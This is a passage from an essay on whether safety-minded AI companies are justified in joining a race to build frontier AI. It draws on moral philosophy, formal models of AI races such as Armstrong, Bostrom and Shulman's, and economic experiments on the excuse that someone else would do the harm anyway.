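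These considerations often defeat the excuse, but Glover admits that they don't always. If the scientist is obscure, has a large family and has almost no chance of other work, the considerations may favour taking the job, and Glover says we should then accept that conclusion. He rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's view that a lie may come into the world, but not through me. He objects that other people usually suffer when we keep our own hands clean.

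It matters a good deal to this conclusion whether the person acting is well known. Glover remarks that it might make a great difference if someone like Bertrand Russell broke with everyone else. Williams sets aside the danger that others might copy George, since George isn't a public figure. The founder of a famous AI company is much more like Russell than like George. Anthropic's race to the top assumes that other companies copy what it does, and if they copy its safety tests they may also copy its decision to build. Glover thought that people should sometimes keep quiet about the cases in which the excuse works, because others would misuse it. A company that has to explain itself to recruits, investors and governments cannot keep quiet, and its rivals can then use the same explanation.

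### Acts that matter only together

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit examines what goes wrong when we judge acts one at a time. He imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet would have been enough to kill. Neither made the victim worse off, because the other bullet would have killed him anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody did anything wrong. Parfit's solution is that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

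This describes frontier AI better than George's story does. The keen chemist will do the work only if George doesn't, but several labs are building at once, and each can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would achieve little. On Parfit's view, this may be true of every lab without excusing any of them. But his principle is less helpful to a lab deciding what to do when the others are determined to go on. A shooter who can't stop the other clearly shouldn't fire as well, but that is because his shot does no good, whereas the labs claim that their work does.

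Parfit thought that replacement sometimes matters. In another of his examples, a flood has trapped a hundred miners, and you and three others can save them by standing on a platform to raise a lift. If a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people by yourself somewhere else, you ought to save the ten. It would be a mistake to stay on the grounds that your "share" of the hundred is twenty-five.

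### Replaceable workers

William MacAskill, a co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, applies this reasoning to jobs. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) he imagines Sophie, who would save ten lives a week at a charity. If the charity would otherwise hire someone who could save nine, Sophie saves only one more by taking the job. She might do more good in a well-paid job, giving away most of her salary.

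MacAskill argues that "someone else will do it" can justify taking even a morally controversial job. If Sophie works as an engineer for a petrochemical company, the company will probably emit no more carbon dioxide than if someone else had her job, and perhaps a little less, since she cares about the climate. Nobody is worse off and the people who receive her donations are better off, so he compares her to Jim. He thinks she could sometimes take a job in which she does more harm than her replacement would, provided that the harm is an unintended side effect and the good is much greater. He excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as that of a hit man or a concentration camp guard.

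MacAskill is willing to grant that Williams is right about George. But he says many young people have no deep commitment against the industries they might join, and some who have one are mistaken about what it requires. Friedrich Engels hated capitalism but worked for years in a capitalist firm to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have. A lab founder who has built a life around making AI safe could make the same reply to Williams, so integrity doesn't always favour staying out.

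MacAskill's other historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews. His story is a striking case for taking part, but a poor precedent for a frontier lab because, as MacAskill stresses, Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than his replacement would have. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model. That brings it closer to what Schindler did, but Anthropic's strategy depends on staying near the frontier.

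MacAskill also notes that if an employer chooses well, the person it would have hired instead will be slightly worse at the job. Sophie is therefore less useful to a charity than she seems, but a talented person in a harmful job does more harm than the replacement would. George avoids this problem only because the older chemist pulls strings for him and the alternative is a keener man. In 2015, 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* said that people who fit a job well are "probably not especially replaceable", and that a confident claim to have little impact needs much more detailed analysis. An AI company that recruits the best researchers in the world, and tells investors so, can hardly claim that anyone else would have done the work as well.

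A reply to MacAskill published by the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, considers the harm done by a whole industry. It quotes a writer with three decades on Wall Street, who asks how much everyone in the business of turning mortgages into securities would have to give to charity to undo the harm they caused, and answers, "More than they have ever made." Even if each banker was replaceable and gave generously, the industry would not have come close to repairing the damage. The reply also observes that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but less troubled by harm they share in causing.

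### Dirty hands

According to MacAskill's defence, a participant who leaves nobody worse off has done no wrong and has little to regret. There is a better case for calling participation courageous when the participant admits the wrong and accepts responsibility for it. The German sociologist Max Weber laid out the basis for this view in his 1919 lecture "Politics as a Vocation". He contrasted an ethic of conviction, whose followers do what is right and leave the results to God, with an ethic of responsibility, whose followers answer for the results they could foresee. Under the second ethic, a politician has no right to assume that other people will behave well. A developer who builds AI because they expect careless rivals to build it is reasoning in the same way.

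The political philosopher Michael Walzer develops the idea in *Political Action* (1973). He imagines a politician who wins office on a promise to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to explode within twenty-four hours, and a captured leader probably knows where they are. The politician orders him tortured, despite believing that torture is always wrong. Walzer holds that the politician may have done exactly what he should have done and is still guilty of a moral crime. His hands are dirty, and a politician who cared only about politics "would pretend that they were clean". His willingness to admit and bear the guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is a good man.

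A lab leader could be courageous in this sense by believing that exposing the public to this danger is wrong, concluding that refusing would leave the public in more danger, saying both things openly, and accepting blame even if all went well. Joe Benton's former colleagues at Anthropic, who fear taking part in enormous harm, are close to what Walzer has in mind. Walzer borrows a distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin, that an excuse typically admits a fault while a justification denies one. Amodei's "middle way" is a justification, because someone who has found the middle way between two errors has nothing to feel guilty about.

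Walzer gives several reasons to be careful with the comparison. His politician had steadfastly opposed the war and had no responsibility for it. Voters had also given him his office, and a politician claims to act in other people's name. Walzer allows that people can dirty their hands in private life, and Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, thinks we should detach the problem from politics altogether. But the founders of AI companies hold no such office, and the office is a large part of what entitles Walzer's politician to put other people at risk. Walzer also thinks most of us probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might be forced to do terrible things, and the founders chose not to use that right.

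Another of Walzer's examples applies to the replacement claim. Firing squads sometimes load a few rifles with blanks so that no member knows whether he fired a fatal shot. Walzer sees no harm in this if the execution is just. But if a man believes the prisoner is innocent and takes part anyway for some overriding reason, taking comfort in the blanks shows that his belief was not morally serious. "Someone else would have built it" can comfort people in the same way. It may be a good reason to act, but if it makes a person who believes the danger is real feel better about taking part, that belief is not morally serious either.

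Walzer also distrusts leaders who suffer in public. He is suspicious of Weber's tragic hero because "he himself fixes the price he pays", and would prefer a definite penalty that society helps to set. He complains too that Weber admired the moment when a responsible person says "I can do no other", but never said when that moment comes. This is a practical problem for an AI lab that accepts the ethic of responsibility, because it still needs to know what would make it stop.

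In "Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship" (1964), Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who fled Nazi Germany, considered officials who had stayed in their posts under Hitler to prevent something worse. She wrote that their argument was weak because people who choose the lesser evil very quickly forget that they chose an evil. The regime had moved in stages, and at each stage the officials could argue that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

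People at an AI company could also forget that the lesser evil they chose is still an evil, even if the company is nothing like the Nazi state. Each new model is only a little more dangerous than the last, and stopping always seems to help a less careful rival. Arendt and Walzer agree that the lesser evil remains wrong, but they disagree about whether people can be relied on to remember that. Arendt seems mostly right, at least about people who work among others who have made the same choice. MacAskill concedes that colleagues may corrupt an idealist in a lucrative job, and he recommends declaring one's intentions publicly or signing a legally binding deed to give the money away. If that is prudent for one banker, a company that means to build something dangerous for good reasons probably needs rules that its own leaders can't easily rewrite.

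### George becomes rich

Some invented numbers make it easier to compare George with a company. The keen chemist would finish a new weapon in five years, and George, working without enthusiasm, would take seven. By accepting the job, George delays the weapon by two years and rescues his family. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would also consider the side effects Glover describes, but these are probably small because George is obscure and has no other offers, so the consequentialist tells him to accept. Williams still thinks George should refuse, and that his wish to have no part in the work is a reason in itself.

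In a different version of the story, George accepts the job for the same reasons and turns out to be brilliant at it. He persuades the government to triple the budget and hires thirty chemists, most of whom would otherwise have been making medicines. The weapon is ready in three years. A foreign government hears of his progress and doubles its own programme. George becomes rich from his share of the profits. He still opposes chemical weapons and gives speeches about how dangerous they are, and when people ask why he makes the weapons, he says that somebody else would have taken the job.

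Someone else would have taken the job, but George produced the weapon two years earlier than the keen chemist would have, so he can no longer claim that the same weapon would have arrived at about the same time without him. He also loses the original reason for thinking him the safer choice, which was that he would be slower. He could offer another reason, such as better locks on the stores or a government less likely to use the weapon, but he would need evidence for it. Unlike the original George, who influenced no one, he has a great deal of influence. So far it has made a rival hurry, though he might also persuade that rival to store its weapons more safely. He may say that he needs the real weapon to develop an antidote, which parallels the claim that safety research needs frontier models. The change in the example doesn't undermine this claim, but people need the antidote sooner because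 of him.

The rich George has a better reply, which is to compare himself with the foreign programme instead of the keen chemist. If that programme would have had the weapon six months after him, he brought the danger forward by only six months, and he might have used that time well. This could be a good argument, but it depends on when the programme would have had the weapon without him, not on when it is likely to have it now that he has frightened the people running it. It also has nothing to do with who would have filled his post.

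A junior engineer who joins a large AI company is more like the first George, though 80,000 Hours's point about people who fit their jobs well still applies. Somebody who founds such a company, raises billions of dollars and recruits hundreds of researchers is more like the second. The comparison is unfair to both in one respect, because George's laboratory makes only weapons, while AI may also cure diseases. A consequentialist should count those benefits, but only for the extra time people have them because of the company's work.

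### What counting misses and what it supplies

With these numbers a consequentialist will condemn the rich George too. But if his antidote happens to save more people than the weapon kills, the consequentialist has to say it was good that he took the job. A virtue ethicist, who asks what an act shows about a person's character and judgement, can still fault him, because he had no grounds for expecting the good result and his opposition to the weapons had stopped affecting what he did. Williams mentions in a footnote the Socratic idea that courage is especially connected with keeping a clear sense of what one regards as most important, and George has lost that sense however well things turn out.

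Glover says consequentialists have every reason to encourage honesty, loyalty and a horror of killing, because these traits usually do good. They can encourage guilt for the same reason. But as Walzer points out, it is hard to go on feeling guilty if you believe that you did nothing wrong and that your guilt is merely useful. A virtue ethicist can avoid this difficulty by saying that a lab leader who has put millions of people at risk should be troubled because it is a troubling thing to have done.

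A virtue ethicist can't learn from George's character whether the weapon came two years early. That takes an estimate of what other people would have done, and Aristotle's person of practical wisdom needs it as much as a utilitarian does. Making the estimate also guards against vanity about one's own goodness. Glover imagines a Jim who refuses to shoot. If Jim says that he can't do it, we see an admirable trait that has too strong a hold on him. A vain Jim might instead explain that he has read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and must keep his integrity even if nineteen more people die. The example is unfair to Williams, who thought that Jim should probably shoot, but the criticism is fair when applied to anyone who refuses to work on AI without asking whether the refusal leaves other people in more danger.

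## What models of a race say about a careful entrant

How much harm the rich George did depends on how his rivals would have behaved without him. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of AI races that address this kind of question. The models leave out nearly everything about real companies, but they show which assumptions determine whether another competitor raises or lowers the risk.

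### How caution falls in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a level of skill between zero and some maximum, μ. Each team then chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Caution slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its caution, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Only the winner's caution then affects the outcome. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

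Each team assigns a value of 1 to its own success, 0 to a disaster and 1 − e to a rival's success, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that takes slightly fewer precautions wins slightly more often, but its AI is more dangerous when it wins. The extra danger deters a team less when there are many teams, because it will probably lose anyway. With n teams, these two effects balance when caution equals μ ÷ (e × n), capped at 1. If e is 1 and μ is 2, two teams take full precautions and there is no risk of disaster. Five teams each choose a caution of 0.4, and the risk is 60%.

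The risk is higher when the teams know more. If each of the two teams knows its own skill, the risk rises from zero to 33%, because a team that finds itself weak takes more risks to make up for it. If they also know each other's skill, the risk is 42%. The leader can then be only as careful as its lead allows, so it takes less care when the runner-up is close, which is discouraging for a careful leader whose rivals are only months behind.

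Extra teams raise the risk in nearly every version of the model. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to address the number of teams was to encourage them to merge.

All the teams in the model have the same preferences and differ only in luck, so it can't show that a more careful entrant would make things worse. But every team thinks disaster is the worst outcome, and they skimp on safety anyway. The belief that it would be terrible for somebody else to win is a large part of why safety-minded labs exist. In the model, this belief counts as enmity, and more enmity always means more risk. The enmity may be justified because the rival's AI really would be worse, but a team with good reasons for its enmity feels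 the same pressure to hurry.

### What one lab's restraint does to its rivals

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number, they keep racing even though they expect the arrival of AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article by her school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

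This is the better-us-than-them argument without any claim to be careful. A firm could find it convincing while believing its own AI was as dangerous as everyone else's, so a lab's use of the argument is no evidence that the lab is safer.

The same model also partly supports the defenders. If one firm can convincingly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could also help in some circumstances. That project is the closest these models come to a careful entrant that does good, but it has no investors and doesn't need to win.

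Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models what happens when a lab holds back. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. It bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and arriving early improves its chance of a commercial prize. Two labs spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. Three labs spend 50%, and the probability is 75%. Gan assumes in this comparison that the total danger at any given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the whole increase comes from the labs hurrying each other.

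If one of the three cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two slow from 50% to 35% and the probability of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that bound all three would reduce it to 6%. Gan emphasises how far one lab's restraint falls short of a common rule. But 18 points is a large reduction for one company to achieve, so on these numbers it isn't pointless for one lab to stop alone.

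Two other results are less favorable to the influence claim. When one lab slows only slightly, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what the labs would be worth without it. When safety research becomes more productive, the labs in Gan's model race faster, which cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the gain. Anthropic's plan to publish safety methods for rivals to adopt might lose some of its benefit in the same way.

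*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with a public exchange in January 2026, when Hassabis and Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. The paper models two firms, each of which develops its technology until it chooses to stop for good. If the danger is small compared with the profits, a firm carries on whatever its rival does. If the danger is large, a firm wants to stop if its rival stops too. Whether both stop depends on how quickly each can see that the other has stopped and how far each trusts the other to be rational, and with too little trust they race until disaster.

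A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets the firms slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. It compares two outcomes, racing and pacing. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can keep new models hidden for longer.

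This is compatible with the earlier finding that teams are safer when they know less, because the two findings concern different kinds of knowledge. Learning that a rival is almost level gives a team a reason to cut corners, whereas seeing that a rival has stopped makes it safer for the team to stop too. A careful lab could therefore be useful without winning, if others believed its promises and could check them, and if it kept them even when doing so put it at a disadvantage.

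Danger makes firms more cautious in some models, but not all. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe might be, because it would harm all of them whoever caused it and so cancels out when each player compares racing with waiting. Fudenberg and Koh's firms behave differently because one firm's decision to stop can lead the other to stop.

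### Is it a race at all?

Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the risks, argued in TIME in 2023 that AI isn't a classic arms race. In an arms race one side can always, in theory, get ahead and win, but with AI the winner may be the AI itself. She compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that sprinting may break the ice, that Bob might sprint anyway, and that "I can sprint more carefully than Bob".

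People often answer that the companies are plainly racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, replies that racing may not be in their interest, even if they compete fiercely. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. It matters whether the incentives really reward speed, because people use the race to justify endangering others and giving up on agreements.

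Building another frontier AI helps only if there is good reason to think the lab can control it. This is true even if, as a defender of the labs might say, a lab that stays out of the race is no safer when a rival builds an AI that harms everyone.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a related case about states. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. They argue that if this is true, racing invites an attack from the losing state, makes a loss of control more likely and more damaging, and endangers democracy in the winning state by concentrating power in a few hands.

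They therefore call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, two states that both hold back get 10 points each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2, which is 8 fewer than if it had also held back, and the other gets 0.

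Katzke and Futerman also explain why a state might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. But the 20% depends partly on what China expects the United States to do, so if each side announces that it must build because the other will, both will end up building.

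Restraint is in some ways easier for companies than for states. A lab that holds back risks losing customers, which is much less frightening than conquest, and a government can impose the same rule on all the rival labs in its country. But as Grace points out, whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to the public and a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and money. For them, the private rewards of winning might be large enough to turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

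*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI sooner than others, which usually means avoiding limits on oneself and trying to slow competitors. A lab that asks for laws to limit its own speed isn't simply racing in this sense, even if it is moving fast.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Without the careful company, one rival would build powerful AI with a 20% risk of disaster. The careful company enters with a one in three chance of finishing first, and a 10% risk of disaster if it does. The total risk is then a third of 10% plus two thirds of the rival's risk. If the rival doesn't react, the total falls to 16.7% and entering was a good idea. If the rival hurries, its risk rises. Above 25%, the total exceeds the original 20% and entering has made things worse.

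Now suppose the entrant misjudged itself and its true risk is 18%. It is still safer than its rival, so the safer-hands claim is still true. But the limit falls from 25% to 21%, so entry does harm if the rival hurries even a little.

| Rival's risk after entry | Total risk if the entrant's is 10% | Total risk if the entrant's is 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 14% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 19.3% |
| 21% | 17.3% | 20% |
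| 25% | 20% | 22.7% |
| 28% | 22% | 24.7% |

An entrant can reverse this result by influencing its rival. Suppose entry at first makes the rival hurry, raising the rival's risk to 28% and the total to 22%. The rival then copies the entrant's safety tests, and its risk drops to 16%. The total is now 14%, or 16.7% if the entrant underestimated its own risk. With the rival at 16%, the entrant's own risk could be as high as 28% without pushing the total above 20%. Cutting the rival's risk by one percentage point lowers the total twice as much as cutting the entrant's by one point, because the rival is twice as likely to win.

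If the entrant won half the time instead, the rival's risk could rise to 30% before entry did any harm. This is the best argument for trying to lead, but trying to win more often is likely to make the rival hurry.

The example follows Armstrong and colleagues in assuming that only the first AI matters. If both companies finish within a few months and either AI could cause a disaster, the entrant's risk adds to the rival's instead of replacing it. If the entrant's risk is 10%, the rival's is 20%, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one AI causes a disaster is 28%. Entry would then do no harm only if it cut the rival's risk to about 11% or less. A company with rivals close behind therefore needs either a lot of influence over them or a good use for its lead.

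### Who decides to enter

There is reason to expect even an honest entrant to underestimate its own risk. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider several people who can each take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, and each acts on their own judgement. The action will then happen more often than it should, because only one of them has to decide to take it.

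Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five scientists could each release a harmful technology, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 41%, and with twenty scientists it is 88%. This is true even if none of them is careless or selfish. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner is the bidder who valued the item most and so has often paid too much.

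Many people could have started a frontier lab or joined the founders of one. Those who thought that they couldn't make the technology safe, or that entering would only speed up the race, mostly did something else. The people who founded labs are therefore likely to be those most optimistic about their own chances. This selection would happen even if each person's estimate were as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. It can also repeat, as it may have with OpenAI and then Anthropic, because each new group needs only to believe that it would be more careful than the last.

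This differs from the overconfidence of Aristotle's hopeful people, because founders can reason carefully from good evidence and still be the ones whose estimates happened to be too optimistic. When they judge whether their confidence is well founded, they should give weight to other informed people's decisions not to enter after considering the same question.

Writers disagree about how much weight this deserves. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recommends a principle that discourages people from acting alone in such cases. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a forum post, replies that people who know they may be wrong can allow for it when they decide. This is a good reply, but it helps only people who make the allowance. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another post, defends acting alone and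 points out that the 2016 paper concedes that history doesn't clearly support its principle. Inventors and reformers have often been right when nearly everyone around them was wrong.

The curse also applies better to the founding of the first frontier lab than to that of the fourth. Once several companies are building the technology, a newcomer no longer decides alone whether it will exist. But the newcomer still decides whether to add another competitor to the race, and its optimism affects that decision.

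### Where the numbers come from

None of these models can settle whether a careful lab should have entered, because the two sides disagree about the numbers that go into them. Gan calls his inputs illustrative. He took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three labs would race at the speed he had assumed. When he starts from 25% instead, a common rule makes a difference of 21 percentage points rather than 69. Below about 12%, no strength of competition makes his labs race at that speed.

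The rival's reaction is just as uncertain. Its direction can change within a single model, and evidence about real companies is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of their long-term effectiveness is limited. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by someone who teaches philosophy, has sliders that let readers enter their own probability of doom. That is an honest way to present such a model, but a company deciding whether to build has to settle on one set of numbers.

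## Experiments on the excuse and on self-serving judgement

A lab that enters the race has to estimate how quickly and how carelessly its rivals would build without it, and some estimates make its own plans look much better than others do. Economists have run experiments on what people do when they can truthfully say that somebody else would do the harm anyway, and on whether people's beliefs change when they have something to gain.

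### Eight mice

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people in Bonn, most of them undergraduates, €10 each to agree to the killing of healthy young mice. (A person is pivotal if their own choice settles the outcome.) The participants first watched a video of gas killing four mice. Then 124 decided alone, each about one mouse, while the other 128 decided simultaneously in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake in each group. If even one member of a group agreed, all eight mice died.

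Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. Every group included at least one person who took it, so all the groups' mice died. If deciding in a group had no effect, a gap this large would still appear about one time in 25, so the result is not overwhelming evidence by itself.

Falk and colleagues explain the gap with a calculation. Suppose the death of eight mice would bother someone five times as much as €10 would please them. Deciding alone, this person would refuse the money. In a group, refusing saves the mice only if the seven others refuse too, so if the person thinks the chance of that is below one in five, taking the money looks better. Each person who reasons like this makes it less likely that anyone else's refusal will save the mice, so people with stronger objections take the money too. From the participants' choices and stated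 beliefs, Falk and colleagues estimated that only 8.9% would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone, and that about 14% would refuse whatever they expected the others to do.

In groups of eight, the estimates imply that with enough practice almost everyone who cares about results would take the money. In groups of three, several outcomes are possible, ranging from 14% to 85.5% agreeing to the killing, depending on what the members expect of each other. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so their expectations of each other could matter a good deal.

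A second experiment, with 481 people, replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. Alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves instead of giving €15. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed a donation of €120, 58.3% kept the money. The participants then unexpectedly had to choose again. People who decided alone hardly changed, but in the groups the selfish share rose by 12.5 percentage points after members learned that somebody had destroyed the first donation.

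Falk and colleagues also had 30 groups choose one person at a time, with everyone able to see the earlier choices. Of the people who went first, 43.3% took the €10, much like people deciding alone. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, 145 of the 153 people still to choose took the money. When the groups played again, 76.7% of the people who went first took it. Founding the fourth frontier lab differs from founding the first in a similar way, because the excuse gets easier for each newcomer. Anyone who has seen restraint fail once is also less willing to hold back when choosing first.

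Participants did not need to deceive themselves to use the excuse. People in the charity groups overestimated their chance of being pivotal, and so did 87 observers who were not playing. Those who took the money were right that somebody else would do it, and no group of eight that chose simultaneously saved its mice or its donation. This is Parfit's point that acts can be harmless individually but harmful together.

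An AI company's excuse is weaker than a participant's in one way and stronger in another. A second lab can make the first one hurry, whereas a second person who took the money in the experiment added nothing to the harm. But a company can also claim to be safer than its rivals, and no participant could claim to kill mice more humanely than another. Boris Johnson made that kind of claim as foreign secretary in 2016, when some MPs wanted to suspend British arms sales to Saudi Arabia. He said other Western countries would happily fill the gap with "nothing like the same compunctions". Falk and colleagues cite Glover on side effects of this sort, and suspect that they are often mere excuses. They may well be right, but an experiment with mice can't show whether a particular lab is safer than its rivals.

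The researchers had their own replacement argument. The mice were surplus animals, bred for research but unsuited to it, and laboratories commonly gas such mice. The experiment therefore saved many that would otherwise have died, though the participants learned this only afterwards. The argument is good because the researchers knew what would have happened to the mice without the experiment, whereas AI companies have to guess what would happen if they didn't build frontier AI.

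### When a norm gets in the way

Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison over the collapse of the energy company Enron, said that if he had refused to go along "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". Bartling and Özdemir (2017), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested when people act on this excuse. They compared situations in which another participant could take a selfish action if the first one declined with situations in which nobody else could. People were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could do it instead, but only where no social norm classed the action as immoral.

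In *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, Bartling (2015) wrote that people who faced a clear norm behaved as if they focused only on their own conduct. Williams thought George the chemist was entitled to think in a similar way. Bartling and Özdemir were more cautious when they published the work in a journal in 2023, calling the data "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

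This is hard to reconcile with the mouse experiment, since many people would say that gassing an animal for €10 is wrong. Perhaps the norm was weaker than it sounds, because nearly half the participants broke it when they were deciding alone and had no excuse.

If Bartling and Özdemir are right, how tempting the excuse is to AI developers depends on what their field condemns. A researcher who trains a more capable model can still expect admiration, even from colleagues who think such models are dangerous. If so, Glover's point that refusing weapons work makes it less respectable could matter more than it seems, because a norm may stop people from using the excuse. Anthropic's race to the top is also an attempt to create norms, but norms about how to build would not make the excuse for building any less available.

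Competition may strengthen the excuse. Giorgia Romagnoli, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, and her co-authors compared markets where each trader deals in a single unit with markets where traders deal in several. In the multi-unit markets, others can more easily make a trade that a scrupulous person turns down. They found that morals eroded completely in these markets, mainly because of the replacement excuse. Market experience also led people to believe that others were less moral than they really were.

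A well-known 2013 experiment by Falk and Szech seemed to show that trading erodes moral values. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated it and got the same main result, but with further treatments they found that playing repeatedly, not trading, had caused the change. An AI company would be exposed to either effect, because it competes and also faces much the same decision with every new model.

### Thinking the worst of a rival

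People may expect harm from others because they have good grounds to, or because the belief suits them. Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015), in *Conveniently Upset*, tried to separate these reasons with a game in which an Allocator and a Seller start with ten tokens each. The Allocator decides how to divide all twenty. At the same time, the Seller decides how to cash them in, and can accept a lower price for every token in return for a private side payment, in effect a bribe.

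Some Allocators could move up to eight tokens and others only two. Sellers did not know which limit their Allocator had, and the Allocators knew this, so the limit gave Allocators no reason to expect different behaviour from the Seller. The Allocators who could take more did have a stronger motive to think badly of the Seller, and 85% of them thought their Seller had taken the bribe, against 48% of those who could move only two.

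In *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2019) repeated the game in Zurich with 212 people and found a similar gap. They also asked 55 observers, who had nothing to gain from thinking badly of anyone, to estimate how many Sellers had taken the bribe.

| Who estimated | Average estimate of Sellers who took the bribe |
|---|---|
| Allocators who could move two tokens | 33% |
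| Allocators who could move eight tokens | 47% |
| Neutral observers | 46% |
| *Sellers who really took it* | *42%* |

Allocators who could take a lot judged the Sellers about right, while those who could take little thought too well of them. Ging-Jehli and colleagues suggest that we like to think well of somebody we are sharing with, and that the chance to take more weakens this wish without making us cynical. Other replications have been less successful. In one, with 118 participants and slightly different rules, the gap was reversed, with 57% of Allocators who could take a lot expecting the bribe, against 86% of those who could take little. The evidence that self-interest makes people think worse of their opponents is therefore weaker than it looked in 2015.

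Ging-Jehli and colleagues ran another game that is closer to the reasoning of a safety-minded lab, because a player can strike first in self-defence. The two players, Ann and Bob, each start with ten chips. Ann can take as many of Bob's chips as she likes. Bob can then spend any he has left to take chips from her, two for each one he spends, so the more Ann takes, the fewer he can take from her.

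Of the 80 people who played Ann, 50 took all ten chips. On average, the Anns' expectations of Bob were close to what the 80 Bobs chose and to what 80 neutral observers guessed, so there was no sign overall that the Anns exaggerated the threat to excuse themselves. But those who took everything had expected a Bob who was left alone to take about 8.2 chips from them, while the other Anns had expected 4.2. The Bobs' actual figure was about 5.6, so the Anns who took everything were too pessimistic about Bob.

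This can happen without anyone distorting a belief, because the people who fear Bob most are the most likely to act. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and it suggests that lab founders may be the people who happen to think worst of their rivals.

These experiments do not show that any particular belief about a rival is false. The people in Zurich who thought too well of the Sellers are also a warning to critics of the labs, because anyone who has decided not to build has a reason to hope that those who do build will behave well.

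It is also unclear whether real stakes would make the distortion larger. Participants in Zurich earned a few francs for each accurate guess. A lab leader gets no such reward and may never find out what rivals would have done, so convenient beliefs can last longer. But lab leaders know far more about their rivals than students know about a stranger, and critics argue with them in public.

### Learning of the reward first

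There is firmer evidence of bias when people judge something other than an opponent. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues asked people to evaluate investments as advisers and gave them an incentive to recommend one. Some learned about the incentive before evaluating the investments, and others only after they had privately formed a view. Those who knew beforehand were more likely to give biased advice, and knowing had changed their own beliefs and preferences about the investments. The study had more than 2,000 participants, according to RIA Intel's *Advisor ethics can resemble a house of mirrors*.

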